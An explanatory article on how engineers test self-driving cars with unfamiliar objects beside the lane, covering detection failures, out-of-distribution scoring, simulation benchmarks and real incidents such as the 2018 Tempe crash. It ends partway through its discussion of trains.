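# Testing Self-Driving Cars with Unexpected Objects: Airplanes, Boats, Elephants, Robots and Trains Beside the Lane

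## What the test is and the terms it needs

Self-driving cars learn to drive from recordings and simulations of traffic, and eventually they meet something that neither contained. Engineers can test for this in advance by placing an unfamiliar object, such as an elephant or an airplane, close to the car's path and watching how the car drives.

Suppose a car is driving itself at 40 km/h and an elephant stands in the next lane, 30 metres ahead. The car driven by the system under test is called the ego vehicle, and the lane directly beside its own is called the adjacent lane, whichever way the traffic in it runs. At about 11 metres a second, the ego vehicle will draw level with the elephant in less than three seconds. If the elephant is standing still, well inside its own lane, the car should drive on, perhaps a little more slowly, but it should brake if the elephant starts to walk across the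 lane line.

The system can get this wrong in two ways. It can fail to react to a real danger and hit an elephant that has stepped out. Or it can brake, swerve or stop for an elephant that is not an obstacle, which is a false reaction. A false reaction can also cause a crash, because a car that stops suddenly in moving traffic may be hit from behind, and a car that swerves may hit whatever is on its other side.

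Both kinds of error have led to recalls, according to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a column in the Chinese trade press. In June 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, recalled 3,871 vehicles because some of them might drive into closed construction zones at speed. Cruise, another American operator, had earlier recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles that misjudged risks and braked hard unnecessarily, in some cases causing collisions and injuries. A test therefore has to count both errors, since a developer can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other.

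### From sensors to a planned path

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), safe driverless operation at scale requires three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Cameras capture colours and the text on signs. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. The elephant appears as a dense cluster of points in the lidar data and as a patch of grey in the camera image. Many research models use only cameras, sometimes a single one facing forward.

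A modular system drives in stages, each handled by a separate program. Detection finds objects in the sensor data, puts a box around each and assigns it a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". Tracking links the boxes from one moment to the next to work out each object's speed and heading. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and speed that avoid those places, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking.

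This division gives each module a clear technical goal, but the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points to the brittle connections between modules. A detector can score well by its own measure and still not give the planner what it needs. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) explains that developers usually train detectors to sort objects into a fixed list of classes, and "elephant" is unlikely to be on the list. The detector may then label the elephant a truck, which might do no harm. It may also miss the elephant and treat it as background, which Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) single out as the critical case in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street-Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure and Transfer Learning*. The tracker then has nothing to track, and the planner acts as if the lane were empty.

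An end-to-end driving model does the same job with one trained network that takes in sensor data and outputs a planned path. Guan and colleagues note that many such models still build boxes, maps or grids of occupied space along the way. These models count as end-to-end because training tunes all of these intermediate outputs to improve the final path.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a driving model built on a network that has already learned from images and text. Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they plan. Researchers hope that general knowledge about the world will help in situations that driving data rarely covers. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), another survey, lists generalization as a strength of the approach but robustness in rare situations as an unsolved problem.

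Some commercial systems are neither fully modular nor fully end-to-end. Waymo has merged many small modules into a few large models, but it keeps a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The design matters little during the test, since the tester scores the driving, but it matters much more when engineers try to explain the result. In a modular system, they can check whether the detector missed the elephant, whereas an end-to-end model may output little besides the path.

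### Four terms

An out-of-distribution object is of a kind absent, or nearly absent, from the system's training data, such as an elephant for a car trained in Ohio. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, gives debris, animals and unfamiliar types of vehicle as examples. Older papers use the terms "anomaly" or "corner case", which Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022) use interchangeably in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*. The industry term "edge case" also covers odd behaviour by ordinary road users.

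Whether an object is out-of-distribution depends on the system as much as on the object, and the distinction is less clear for VLAs. A VLA's underlying network has almost certainly learned from pictures of elephants, but from few, if any, recordings of someone driving past one. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar situations in the driving simulator CARLA, forbids training on its test scenes but allows networks pretrained on internet-scale data, because tracing everything in such data is impractical.

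In an open-loop test, the system plans from fixed recorded input, and the tester scores the plan without carrying it out. For example, the tester feeds the model a few camera frames with an elephant added and checks whether the path it plans for the next four seconds touches the elephant.

In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next. If the car brakes, for example, the elephant appears to grow more slowly in the next frames. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report on a simulator, describes one such loop. The driving model sends its action to a simulation program, which updates the position of the ego vehicle. A second model generates the camera images for the new position, and those images go back to the driving model. In NVIDIA's tests, the driving model replanned every 533 milliseconds. A car at 40 km/h moves about six metres in that time.

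Open-loop tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but Guan and colleagues object that they cannot measure how a system recovers from its own mistakes. Waymo compares replaying recorded data to stepping into a video in which the traffic doesn't react to what you do. If a plan slows the car only slightly near the elephant, it may be the first of several that add up to a stop, or the next plan may speed the car up again. A single plan cannot show which will happen. A closed-loop test can, but it usually uses artificial images, and a model may react to those differently than to real ones.

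A counterfactual pair is two scenes that are the same except for the object under test, such as the same road and traffic with and without an elephant. Without the second scene, a tester who sees the car slow down cannot tell whether it slowed for the elephant or for the bend behind it. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) made exact pairs by adding a pedestrian or a car to real camera recordings. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so they could trace any change in the planned path to the object. In a closed-loop test, the two scenes match only at the start, because the runs drift apart as soon as the car reacts. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore match only the place, the road and the traffic settings.

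The comparison scene can be empty or contain a familiar object, such as a parked truck. Comparing an elephant with an empty lane shows whether the elephant changes the driving at all, while comparing it with a parked truck shows whether its strangeness does. The truck will often be the more informative comparison because careful drivers slow down a little beside anything large.

### What the adjacent lane adds

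ReactBench-AD places pedestrians and cars, ordinary objects found in any driving dataset, on the path the ego vehicle later drove, at a point it would reach in half a second to two seconds. The correct response is to brake or steer safely around them. Six driving models, four of them vision-language-action models (VLAs), mostly did neither. In the best single result, with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62% of the plans from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 were unsafe.

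But a car that brakes for everything unusual would do very well on a test of this kind. If the object is one lane over, the same braking is a fault, because the ego vehicle will not hit the object by continuing in its lane. The system therefore has to detect the object and also determine whether it needs to respond.

Whether an object beside the lane matters can change within a second, as when an elephant steps sideways. Theodoridis and colleagues use braking at 8 m/s² as their cut-off for collisions that no braking could prevent, and at that rate a car travelling at 40 km/h needs nearly 8 metres to stop. If the elephant steps out 5 metres ahead, braking alone comes too late, so any useful caution has to come before it moves. A trailer carrying an airplane may stay in the adjacent lane while a wing reaches over the line. A boat can hide a person who is about to walk out from behind it. Waymo's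 *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015) describes a similar test on the company's private track, in which people came out of a portable toilet at the roadside, sometimes slowly and sometimes in a rush, while the test car approached at different speeds and distances.

A driving system can detect an object correctly but misjudge whether it affects the car's path. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested several models on a construction site that was beside the ego vehicle's lane but did not block it. PlanT 2.0 swerved as if the site were in its path. Bad perception cannot explain the swerve, because PlanT 2.0 is a privileged planner, which receives the true positions of objects from the simulator instead of sensor data. SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, slowed down and prepared to change lanes, but in most cases then drove on. TransFuser++, which uses both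 camera and lidar, made the opposite error when obstacles did block the lane. It hit large objects that were clearly visible in its lidar data and drew no bounding boxes around them.

False reactions were the smaller problem in Fail2Drive, where the models coped better with harmless distractions than with any other category of unfamiliar scene. But the distractions were things like construction equipment, mailboxes and pedestrians on the sidewalk, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would react to an elephant beside the lane.

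### Why most of these tests run in simulation

Developers can't rely on ordinary driving to test how a car responds to something as rare as an elephant beside the lane. Even a large fleet records mostly routine driving. Laura Major, the head of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the data its fleet collects is helpful, Tech Brew reported. Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to collect every odd case in advance does not work because new ones keep appearing.

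Testing with a real elephant on a closed track would be expensive, and the elephant would not stand in exactly the same place twice, which would spoil the counterfactual pair. The most important version of the test, in which the elephant steps into the lane, would also endanger the elephant and anyone in the car. Gerstenecker and colleagues give cost and danger as reasons for simulating such situations.

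The simulated scene can come from a game engine, edited recordings, or a world model, a learned model that generates the next sensor frames from past frames and the vehicle's actions. Waymo (2026) has used a world model to generate camera and lidar data of an encounter with an elephant, and calls such events almost impossible to capture at scale in reality. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The announcement is good evidence that Waymo can generate the scene, but it doesn't show how well Waymo's cars handle it.

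Gerstenecker and colleagues regard robust driving in the CARLA simulator as necessary but not sufficient for robust driving on real roads, and they do not claim that their results carry over directly.

### The steps in order

Waymo's 2015 procedure already had much of the shape of a modern test. A special team thought up odd situations, staged each one on the track in several variations, and then multiplied the variations in simulation, by the hundreds or thousands. The benchmarks of 2026 add matched comparison scenes and numerical scores. Put together, the steps run as follows:

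1. Choose the object and where to put it. The tester picks something that the training data lacked, then fixes its distance, its position in the adjacent lane and its movement, if any.
2. Define the correct response before the first run. For an elephant that stands still, this might be to stay in the lane without hard braking; for one that steps out early enough, to stop short of it. A tester who leaves this until later will be tempted to find whatever the car did reasonable.
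3. Stage the scene and its counterpart. It pays to check first that a safe way through exists. Gerstenecker and colleagues supply a rule-based privileged planner for this purpose, which itself succeeded on about 95% of their unfamiliar routes.
4. Run the system in both scenes and score the difference, counting ignored dangers and false reactions separately.
5. Find the cause of any failure, correct it and test again. The repeat should vary the object, the distance and the speed, since a corrected system may only have memorised the original scene.

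## Why trained systems misread objects they have not seen

The sensors usually record an elephant in the next lane. Most failures happen later, in the trained software that detects objects, predicts their movement and plans a path.

The sensors sometimes fail. *Perception Simplex* (2022), a paper on collision avoidance, says a solid obstacle may return no usable lidar points when there is dust, smoke, fog or rain in the air, or when its surface is extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent. A thin sheet parallel to the laser beam also returns nothing. Even familiar objects can disappear. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) shows a recording from a commercial driving system in which a black car in the rain reflected too little light to register.

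An elephant is thick and rough, so lidar should detect it easily. An airplane is harder to detect because its skin may be polished metal and its wings are thin when viewed edge-on. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SDAC*, simulated a lidar with 64 beams spread over about 29 degrees for a dataset of unusual road scenes. At 30 metres, neighbouring beams are roughly 24 cm apart, so a wingtip thinner than that can fit between them.

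### A fixed list of classes

Suppose a detector has the classes "car", "truck" and "pedestrian", plus "background" for everything that is not an object. It has no output for "something else", so it has to classify an elephant as one of those three objects or as background. This is closed-set classification, which assumes that everything the detector meets belongs to a class on its list. Bogdoll (2025) points out in *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* that many machine learning systems still rely on this assumption.

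Detectors often classify unfamiliar objects as background, partly because of how they are trained. Training usually treats any part of an image that annotators left without a box as background. If the training images contain a few cows that nobody labelled, the detector learns to ignore cows.

Networks that label every pixel of an image can make the same mistake. Gong and colleagues showed one such network an image of a white bus lying on its side in the road ahead. The network's training had included no "bus" class, and it labelled the bus as a building. The error is understandable, since an overturned bus looks rather like a wall with windows. But buildings don't move and are normally beside the road, so a planner has little need to monitor them.

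The other possible outcome is a confident wrong label. A classifier first produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. It then usually converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, and the sum runs over all the classes on the list. Suppose the detector produces the following logits for the elephant:

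| Class | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 4.0 | 86% |
| Car | 1.5 | 7% |
| Background | 1.0 | 4% |
| Pedestrian | 0.5 | 3% |

The probabilities always add up to 100%, whatever the camera is pointing at. The 86% means only that "truck" scored much higher than the three alternatives. It does not measure how closely the elephant resembles the trucks in the training data, and the resemblance may be slight.

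Some detectors avoid confidently mislabeling an unfamiliar object, such as an elephant, by scoring each class separately, so that every score can be low at once. But detectors normally discard boxes with low scores, so they miss the object instead. *Detecting What Matters* describes both errors as typical of conventional detectors.

### From a label to a box

Labelling the elephant a truck can cause problems even though a planner will avoid trucks too, because later steps rely on the label. One version of Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, uses the label to work out the object's size and position. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) explains that this version's camera detector first predicts a class, then fits a 3D box to the image using templates for that class.

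A detector that applies the wrong template can misjudge an object's distance. An elephant 3 metres tall at a distance of 30 metres looks as tall in the image as a truck 4 metres tall at 40 metres. A detector that estimated distance only from the height of a truck template would therefore place the elephant ten metres too far away. At 40 km/h, the ego vehicle covers those ten metres in 0.9 seconds. Lidar measures distance directly, so this error matters most for systems that use only cameras.

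Boxes also suit airplanes less well than cars and trucks, which more or less fill them. A box that includes both wingtips of a light airplane with an 11-metre wingspan stretches across about three lanes and is mostly empty. A planner that treats the whole box as solid may stop for no reason. If the box covers only the fuselage, the planner may steer the car into a wing.

*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) reports a case in which Apollo produced no box. The researchers ran Apollo 7.0, released in December 2021, in the driving simulator LGSVL. Their software repeatedly added, moved or rotated obstacles, favouring changes that exposed new behaviour or more missed objects. After 1,200 short runs, they let the most worrying ones continue and found eight collisions.

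In one of these, the ego vehicle turned left and hit a deer that was crossing the street. Apollo was combining camera and lidar data but never detected the deer. When the researchers replaced the deer with a pedestrian of ordinary height, Apollo avoided the collision. The comparison ties the crash to the deer rather than to the turn or the road.

Pham and colleagues describe the fault as a failure to detect objects of irregular shape. I am cautious about that explanation because they also report that Apollo struggled with the simulator's deer and turkey, which they describe as smaller than normal pedestrians. These animals differ from pedestrians in both size and shape, so size may also have contributed to the failure.

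An elephant has an irregular shape but is far larger than a person, so a test with one would help separate the effects of shape and size. The simulator also had only one deer model and could not give Apollo radar data, which might have revealed the deer.

A detector can fail to draw a box around an object that the lidar has measured. The lidar that Gong and colleagues simulated records about 130,000 points per scan, and by that specification around 200 would land on the rear of an elephant 30 metres ahead. If the detector draws boxes only around things that resemble its known classes, those points stay in the raw data and are never identified as an object, as with the large obstacles that TransFuser++ hit in the Fail2Drive tests.

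### The Tempe crash

A system can also detect an object in good time and still fail to predict where it will go. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's records to reconstruct what happened.

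Pedestrians and bicycles were both on the system's list of classes, so neither was an unfamiliar object. But Uber's engineers had made no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and the system never labelled her as a pedestrian. Its labels and predictions changed as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
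| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The system based its predictions on an object's previous positions and on a typical goal for its class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to keep following that lane. But whenever an object's label changed, the system discarded the previous positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object each time it relabeled her, and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the system predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane.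 As a result, it did not predict that she would enter the SUV's path until she was almost in front of it.

Uber's system labeled unknown objects "other", assigned them no goal, and treated them as stationary. It did not consider them possible obstacles unless they were directly in the SUV's path. An elephant with this label could have walked towards the SUV's lane without affecting the system's plan until it entered the lane.

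The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system still did not brake hard, because it was designed not to do so when braking could soften a collision but not prevent it. The SUV was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her.

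The labels were only part of the cause. The safety operator had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for its safety culture and for disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking without fully replacing it.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the system. Uber said this version would have identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result comes from the company's own simulation, and it does not show how much the tracking fix contributed because the new version contained other changes.

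Apollo's detection was also unstable. In one collision that Pham and colleagues examined, Apollo detected a pedestrian in only 45% of frames over four seconds. Detection became steady about half a second before impact, too late for the car to stop.

### Shortcuts in planning

An end-to-end driving model may not need to label the elephant, but it can fail for a related reason. These models often learn by imitation, which means training adjusts the network until its planned paths match those of a skilled driver. Suppose the training data contains many lanes closed off with traffic cones, and the driver changes lane every time. The network could match the driver by learning that occupied space means "do not enter", or equally well by learning that a cone means "change lane".

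Relying on the cone is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model picks up a cue that works in its training data but is not the real reason for the correct response. The two rules produce the same driving until the cue and the reason come apart:

| Scene | "Cone means change lane" | "Occupied space means do not enter" |
|---|---|---|
| Cones block the ego vehicle's lane | Changes lane | Changes lane |
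| An elephant blocks the ego vehicle's lane | Drives into the elephant | Stops or changes lane |
| Cones stand only in the adjacent lane | Changes lane, perhaps into the cones | Drives on |
| An elephant stands only in the adjacent lane | Drives on | Drives on |

The last row affects the design of the test because a planner that has learned nothing about elephants will still drive perfectly past a stationary one in the adjacent lane, where it has no effect on the planner's path. The tester can expose the shortcut only by also running a version in which the elephant enters the ego vehicle's lane.

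*Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Eisen and colleagues, 2022) explains that models often learn correlations specific to their training data, which improves their results on similar data but often worsens them on new data. This observation applies to trained networks in general, and the Fail2Drive results provide more direct evidence of shortcuts in driving models.

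Detectors can learn shortcuts too. If nearly every boat in the training images is on water, the network may learn to use the water to recognise boats. A boat on a trailer then lacks a cue the network depends on, even though the boat itself looks the same.

### How systems flag unknown objects

A detector would be more useful if it could report that it does not recognise an object. The simplest approach uses the probabilities that the classifier already produces. The maximum-softmax score is the highest of them:

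$$S(x) = \max_i p_i$$

If the score for an object $x$ falls below a threshold, the system flags the object as unknown. Unfamiliar objects tend to receive lower scores than familiar ones, but there are many exceptions. The elephant in the earlier example scored 0.86, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss it. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would catch the elephant but would also flag any real truck that scored below 0.9.

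The energy score uses the logits directly:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{z_i/T}$$

$T$ is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1, and the logarithm is natural. Familiar objects should have lower (more negative) energy. With $T = 1$, the elephant's four logits give an energy of about −4.15.

Suppose a real truck produces logits that are each 5 points higher than the elephant's (9.0, 6.5, 6.0 and 5.5). Its softmax probabilities are the same as the elephant's, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but its energy is about −9.15. An energy threshold of −6 would therefore flag the elephant but not the truck, which no threshold on the maximum-softmax score could do.

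This works only if unfamiliar objects produce weaker logits, which the formula doesn't guarantee, so some researchers train the network to produce that difference. The survey by Bogdoll and colleagues describes one such method, Virtual Outlier Synthesis, which creates artificial examples just outside the known classes in the network's internal representation. Training then raises the energy of these examples and lowers the energy of familiar objects. This will help the network flag an elephant only if it responds to the elephant as it does to the artificial examples.

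Other methods do not depend on the logits. In one method the survey covers, a second network redraws the camera image from the first network's labels. If the first network labelled the elephant as road, the second draws road in its place, and comparing the two images reveals the elephant.

Lidar is another way to find unknown objects, since a group of points above the road shows that something is there, whatever it is. Bogdoll, Eisen and colleagues grouped such points into clusters of at least 30 and removed the clusters that a lidar detector recognised. They passed the rest to CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, along with a list of 16 ordinary things such as "car" and "tree". If CLIP gave everything on the list a probability below 0.25, the system flagged the object as unknown.

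The method flagged a dumpster in the road, but the researchers could not measure how often it worked because they had no dataset with unknown objects labelled in both camera and lidar data.

### How researchers score the flags

In most benchmarks for unknown objects, a method gives every pixel or lidar point an anomaly score. Researchers then lower the score threshold for flagging step by step and check which pixels the method flags. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an unknown object. Recall is the share of the unknown object's pixels that the method flags.

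Average precision combines precision and recall. Suppose the method ranks an image's three pixels in the order elephant, road, elephant. Precision is 1 at the first elephant pixel and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is about 0.83. A perfect ranking would put both elephant pixels first and score 1.

The other common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), where lower is better. Researchers set the threshold so that the method flags 95% of the unknown pixels, then measure the share of ordinary pixels it also flags.

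A method with a low FPR95 can still raise many false alarms, because unknown objects take up so little of the scene. *ReinSeg* (2026) evaluates a method on 1,960 lidar scans from the STU benchmark. Only 87,499 of the nearly 194 million points, or about one in 2,200, belong to anomalies. A method with an FPR95 of 1% would flag about 42 anomalous points per scan and nearly 1,000 ordinary ones. *ReinSeg* uses average precision as its main measure because it puts more weight on the highest-scoring points, where false alarms do the most damage.

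### Image benchmarks and recent results

Lost and Found, one of the first benchmarks, consists of staged scenes with small objects on the road. StreetHazards used the CARLA simulator to place unfamiliar 3D models in 1,500 street scenes. Its companion, BDD-Anomaly, used real photographs and treated familiar things, including motorcycles and trains, as unknown by leaving them out of training. Fishyscapes pasted objects into existing street photographs and also included part of Lost and Found.

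SegmentMeIfYouCan, released in 2021, returned to real images and split the task into two tracks. *SAFe* (2026) describes one track as containing larger anomalies anywhere in the scene and the other as containing small obstacles on the road. Both datasets are small. Gong and colleagues list 100 images for the first and 327 for the second.

*CODA*, a 2022 benchmark by Li, Chen and colleagues, tests whether detectors can put boxes around unusual objects. Its 1,500 real scenes, selected from more than a million, contain 5,937 objects such as dogs, strollers and wheelchairs.

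Most of the objects were traffic equipment such as cones and barriers. Detectors trained on standard driving datasets achieved at most 12.8% mean average recall, which measures how many objects they found and how accurately they placed the boxes around them. A detector designed to mark unfamiliar objects as unknown did somewhat better but was also unreliable.

Results on the pixel benchmarks have improved a great deal since then. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that maximum softmax and similar older methods score below 15 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, in the larger-anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. The paper's own method, which uses a network trained on images and text, reached an FPR95 of 2.3% on the Fishyscapes images with pasted objects.

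*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9% on the larger-anomaly track. Its best average precision on the Lost and Found images in Fishyscapes was 75.0%, the highest among the methods it compared. The gap suggests that small objects are still harder to find than large ones, which should make detection easier in a test with elephants and airplanes.

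### Why a good score on still images does not show safe driving

If an FPR95 of 2.9% held for a camera image of 2048 by 1024 pixels, the method would wrongly flag some 60,000 of its about two million pixels, enough to fill a square of nearly 250 by 250 pixels. The score is the same whether those pixels are scattered across the sky, where they may do no harm, or form a patch on the road ahead, which may make the car brake unnecessarily.

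The missing 5% of anomalous pixels raise a similar problem. They might be a thin line around the elephant's outline or the trunk, which could be the only part of the animal in the ego vehicle's lane.

Setting the threshold is also difficult. To calculate FPR95, researchers choose the threshold after the test, using the correct answers for the test images. Engineers have to set the threshold in a real car before the car meets an unfamiliar object, and a setting that works for dogs and lost cargo may not work for elephants.

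Still images also can't show whether a method's output is stable over time. A method can score well on average and still lose track of an object in every other frame, and the crashes in Tempe and in the Apollo simulations show how dangerous unstable output can be. The survey by Bogdoll and colleagues classes a method as fast enough to use while driving if it can process more than about 10 frames a second, and several of the methods it covers are too slow. Even at 10 frames a second, a car travelling at 40 km/h moves more than a metre between frames.

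Above all, the benchmarks do not cover what the car should do. On the larger-anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, a method gets full credit for flagging an elephant in a field beside the road, but a car that braked every time an object was flagged would be a hazard. Li and colleagues chose only objects that block a possible path or are about to, so their benchmark does not test whether a system can avoid reacting to harmless objects.

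A system can flag an object correctly and still respond wrongly. Uber's system labelled the woman in Tempe as an unknown object several times and planned as if she would stand still, and some newer driving models describe a hazard accurately but do not brake for it. The tester therefore has to score the driving to find out whether a car will pass the elephant safely.

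## Choosing the object and where to put it

An object is useful in a test if it breaks one of the driving software's many assumptions about what is on the road, so strangeness alone is a poor guide for choosing what to use. Engineers wrote some of these assumptions, and others came from training.

Waymo has used its world model to generate encounters with an elephant, a Texas longhorn, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a car-sized tumbleweed. The elephant and the lion violate much the same assumption, since both are animals that walk wherever they like. A tester who has already used the elephant learns little from the lion beyond the effect of a smaller body. The tumbleweed adds more because it is so light that, despite its size, hitting it may be safer than swerving around it.

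Crash records alone do not provide enough ideas for test objects. Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024), in *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, began with a database of 588 crash reports but found that the cases clustered around a few causes, so they added events from news headlines and their own experience. Their examples include an airplane landing on a highway and a bicycle falling off the vehicle ahead.

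An airplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot and a train make a reasonable working sample because each breaks a different assumption:

| Object | Assumption it breaks | Harmless version | Version that enters the ego lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | An object is about as wide as the distance between its left and right wheels | Carried on a flatbed with its wings removed | Stands in the adjacent lane with a wing across the ego lane |
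| Boat | Anything in a lane has wheels or legs | Rides on a trailer | Slides off the trailer and across the line |
| Elephant | Road users follow the layout of the road | Stands still or walks along its lane | Turns and walks across the line |
| Robot | Anything that moves is a person, an animal or a vehicle | Waits in the adjacent lane | Sets off again into the ego lane |
| Train | The sensors can see the whole object, and it can steer | Passes on a parallel track | Follows a track that crosses the ego lane |

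### The airplane

A car or truck blocks roughly the strip of road its wheels stand on, but an airplane's wheels may fit inside one lane while its wings reach across the lanes on both sides.

An aircraft wing sticking out into a lane has caused a crash on a real road. On 7 January 2023, a two-seat Diamond DA20-C1 made an emergency landing on US 95 near Las Vegas and stopped with a wing extending from the shoulder into a traffic lane. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *3 hurt when aircraft lands on US 95 near Kyle Canyon Road* (2023), a flight instructor flying overhead said that several drivers moved over a lane and passed safely before an SUV driver, who apparently didn't see the wing, ran into it.

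The wing shattered the SUV's windshield, according to Insurance Journal's *Three Hurt as SUV Hit Small Plane After Nevada Highway Landing* (2023). The impact turned the airplane, and its other wing struck at least one of the pilots, who had already climbed out. The SUV driver and both pilots had non-life-threatening injuries.

The crash shows that this awkward geometry occurs outside a simulator, and that people can also fail to notice a wing. Because a human driver made the mistake, it is not evidence of how driving software would perform.

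### The boat

The boat is the most ordinary of the five objects, because people often tow boats on trailers and a system's training data may well include some. A boat lying on the asphalt without a trailer is a hard case because it has no wheels or legs. Most things that block a lane have one or the other, which helps show where the object touches the road and how it might move.

How a boat will move depends on what is underneath it. A boat on a trailer follows the towing car, perhaps at highway speed, while one lying on the road stays put unless it has just fallen off and is still sliding. If a detector outputs only the label "boat", the prediction software cannot distinguish these cases. The falling bicycle in Saffary and colleagues' list poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

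The tester can also compare how the car responds to the same boat in the same place with and without the trailer. If the car drives past the boat on the trailer but stops for the boat on the ground, the boat's shape alone cannot explain the stop. The hull also sits lower without the trailer, so the tester may want to try a low trailer as well.

### The elephant

Vehicles mostly follow lanes, and pedestrians mostly keep to sidewalks and crossings, so prediction software can guess much of their movement from the road layout. The layout is little help in predicting where an elephant will go.

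On 16 April 2024, handlers in Butte, Montana, were washing a circus elephant named Viola when a passing vehicle backfired and frightened her. She walked across Harrison Avenue with a handler chasing her, according to KRTV's *Reactions to elephant on the loose in Butte* (2024). Newsday (2024) reported that she had broken through a fence on the way and stopped noontime traffic on the city's busiest street.

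Viola walked about half a block in the road and then turned into the parking lot of a convenience store and casino, the Coeur d'Alene Press (2024) reported. Circus staff later loaded her into a trailer.

Within a few minutes, the same elephant crossed a street, walked along it and turned off it. A noise prompted these movements, but a driving system that detected it would still have had no good way to predict her route. The tester can copy her movements one at a time, with an elephant that walks along the adjacent lane, one that turns away from the ego vehicle, and one that turns towards it.

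The handler is worth copying too, but a system will probably recognise a running person and may slow down just because of them. The tester should therefore include the handler in both halves of the counterfactual pair or in neither.

### The robot

Driving software often treats people, vehicles and objects differently. It may give a pedestrian extra room, and predict that a vehicle will stay in its lane and an object will stay where it is. A delivery robot is an object, but it crosses streets at crosswalks like a pedestrian, and a person may be steering it remotely.

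On 27 December 2024, a Waymo car turning right in West Hollywood hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot, which a Serve employee was supervising remotely. Waymo's spokesperson said the car braked hard first and made contact at 4 mph (about 6 km/h), according to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024). The spokesperson also said the system had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object, and that Waymo programs its cars to be more cautious around children and pedestrians.

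The label "inanimate" was correct, but it can cause errors if the software predicts that inanimate objects will not move. In Tempe, Uber's system similarly treated objects labelled "other" as stationary. There is no evidence that Waymo's system made this mistake. The robot paused and then set off again as the car was turning, and a pedestrian who did the same might also have been hard to avoid.

A tester could separate the two explanations by running the scene once with the robot and once with a pedestrian who makes exactly the same movements. If the car yields to the pedestrian but hits the robot, the difference in how the system treats them caused the collision.

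The accounts disagree about where the robot paused. TechCrunch reported that it paused at the curb. According to the crash report that Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), the robot had stopped in the leftmost lane while the car began turning into the rightmost one. The robot then started across again, against a "do not cross" signal. If the crash report is right, the collision closely resembled the adjacent-lane test, in which an object waits in another lane, the car continues, and the object moves into its path. Testers can start the robot from either position.

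A self-driving car might give a walking, human-shaped robot the caution meant for pedestrians, and might not give it to Waymo's pedestrian in a T-rex costume. Testing with both would show whether the system depends on the human outline.

### The train

Trains are common but unusually long. If a tram passes 2 metres from the side of the ego vehicle, a side camera with a 90-degree field of view captures only about 4 metres of it. The image may look much like a wall, so a network could mistake the tram for a structure, as one did when it labelled an overturned bus as a building.

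The train's speed can also be difficult to measure. If both ends are out of view, the visible part may look the same from frame to frame, leaving the tracker no movement to measure.

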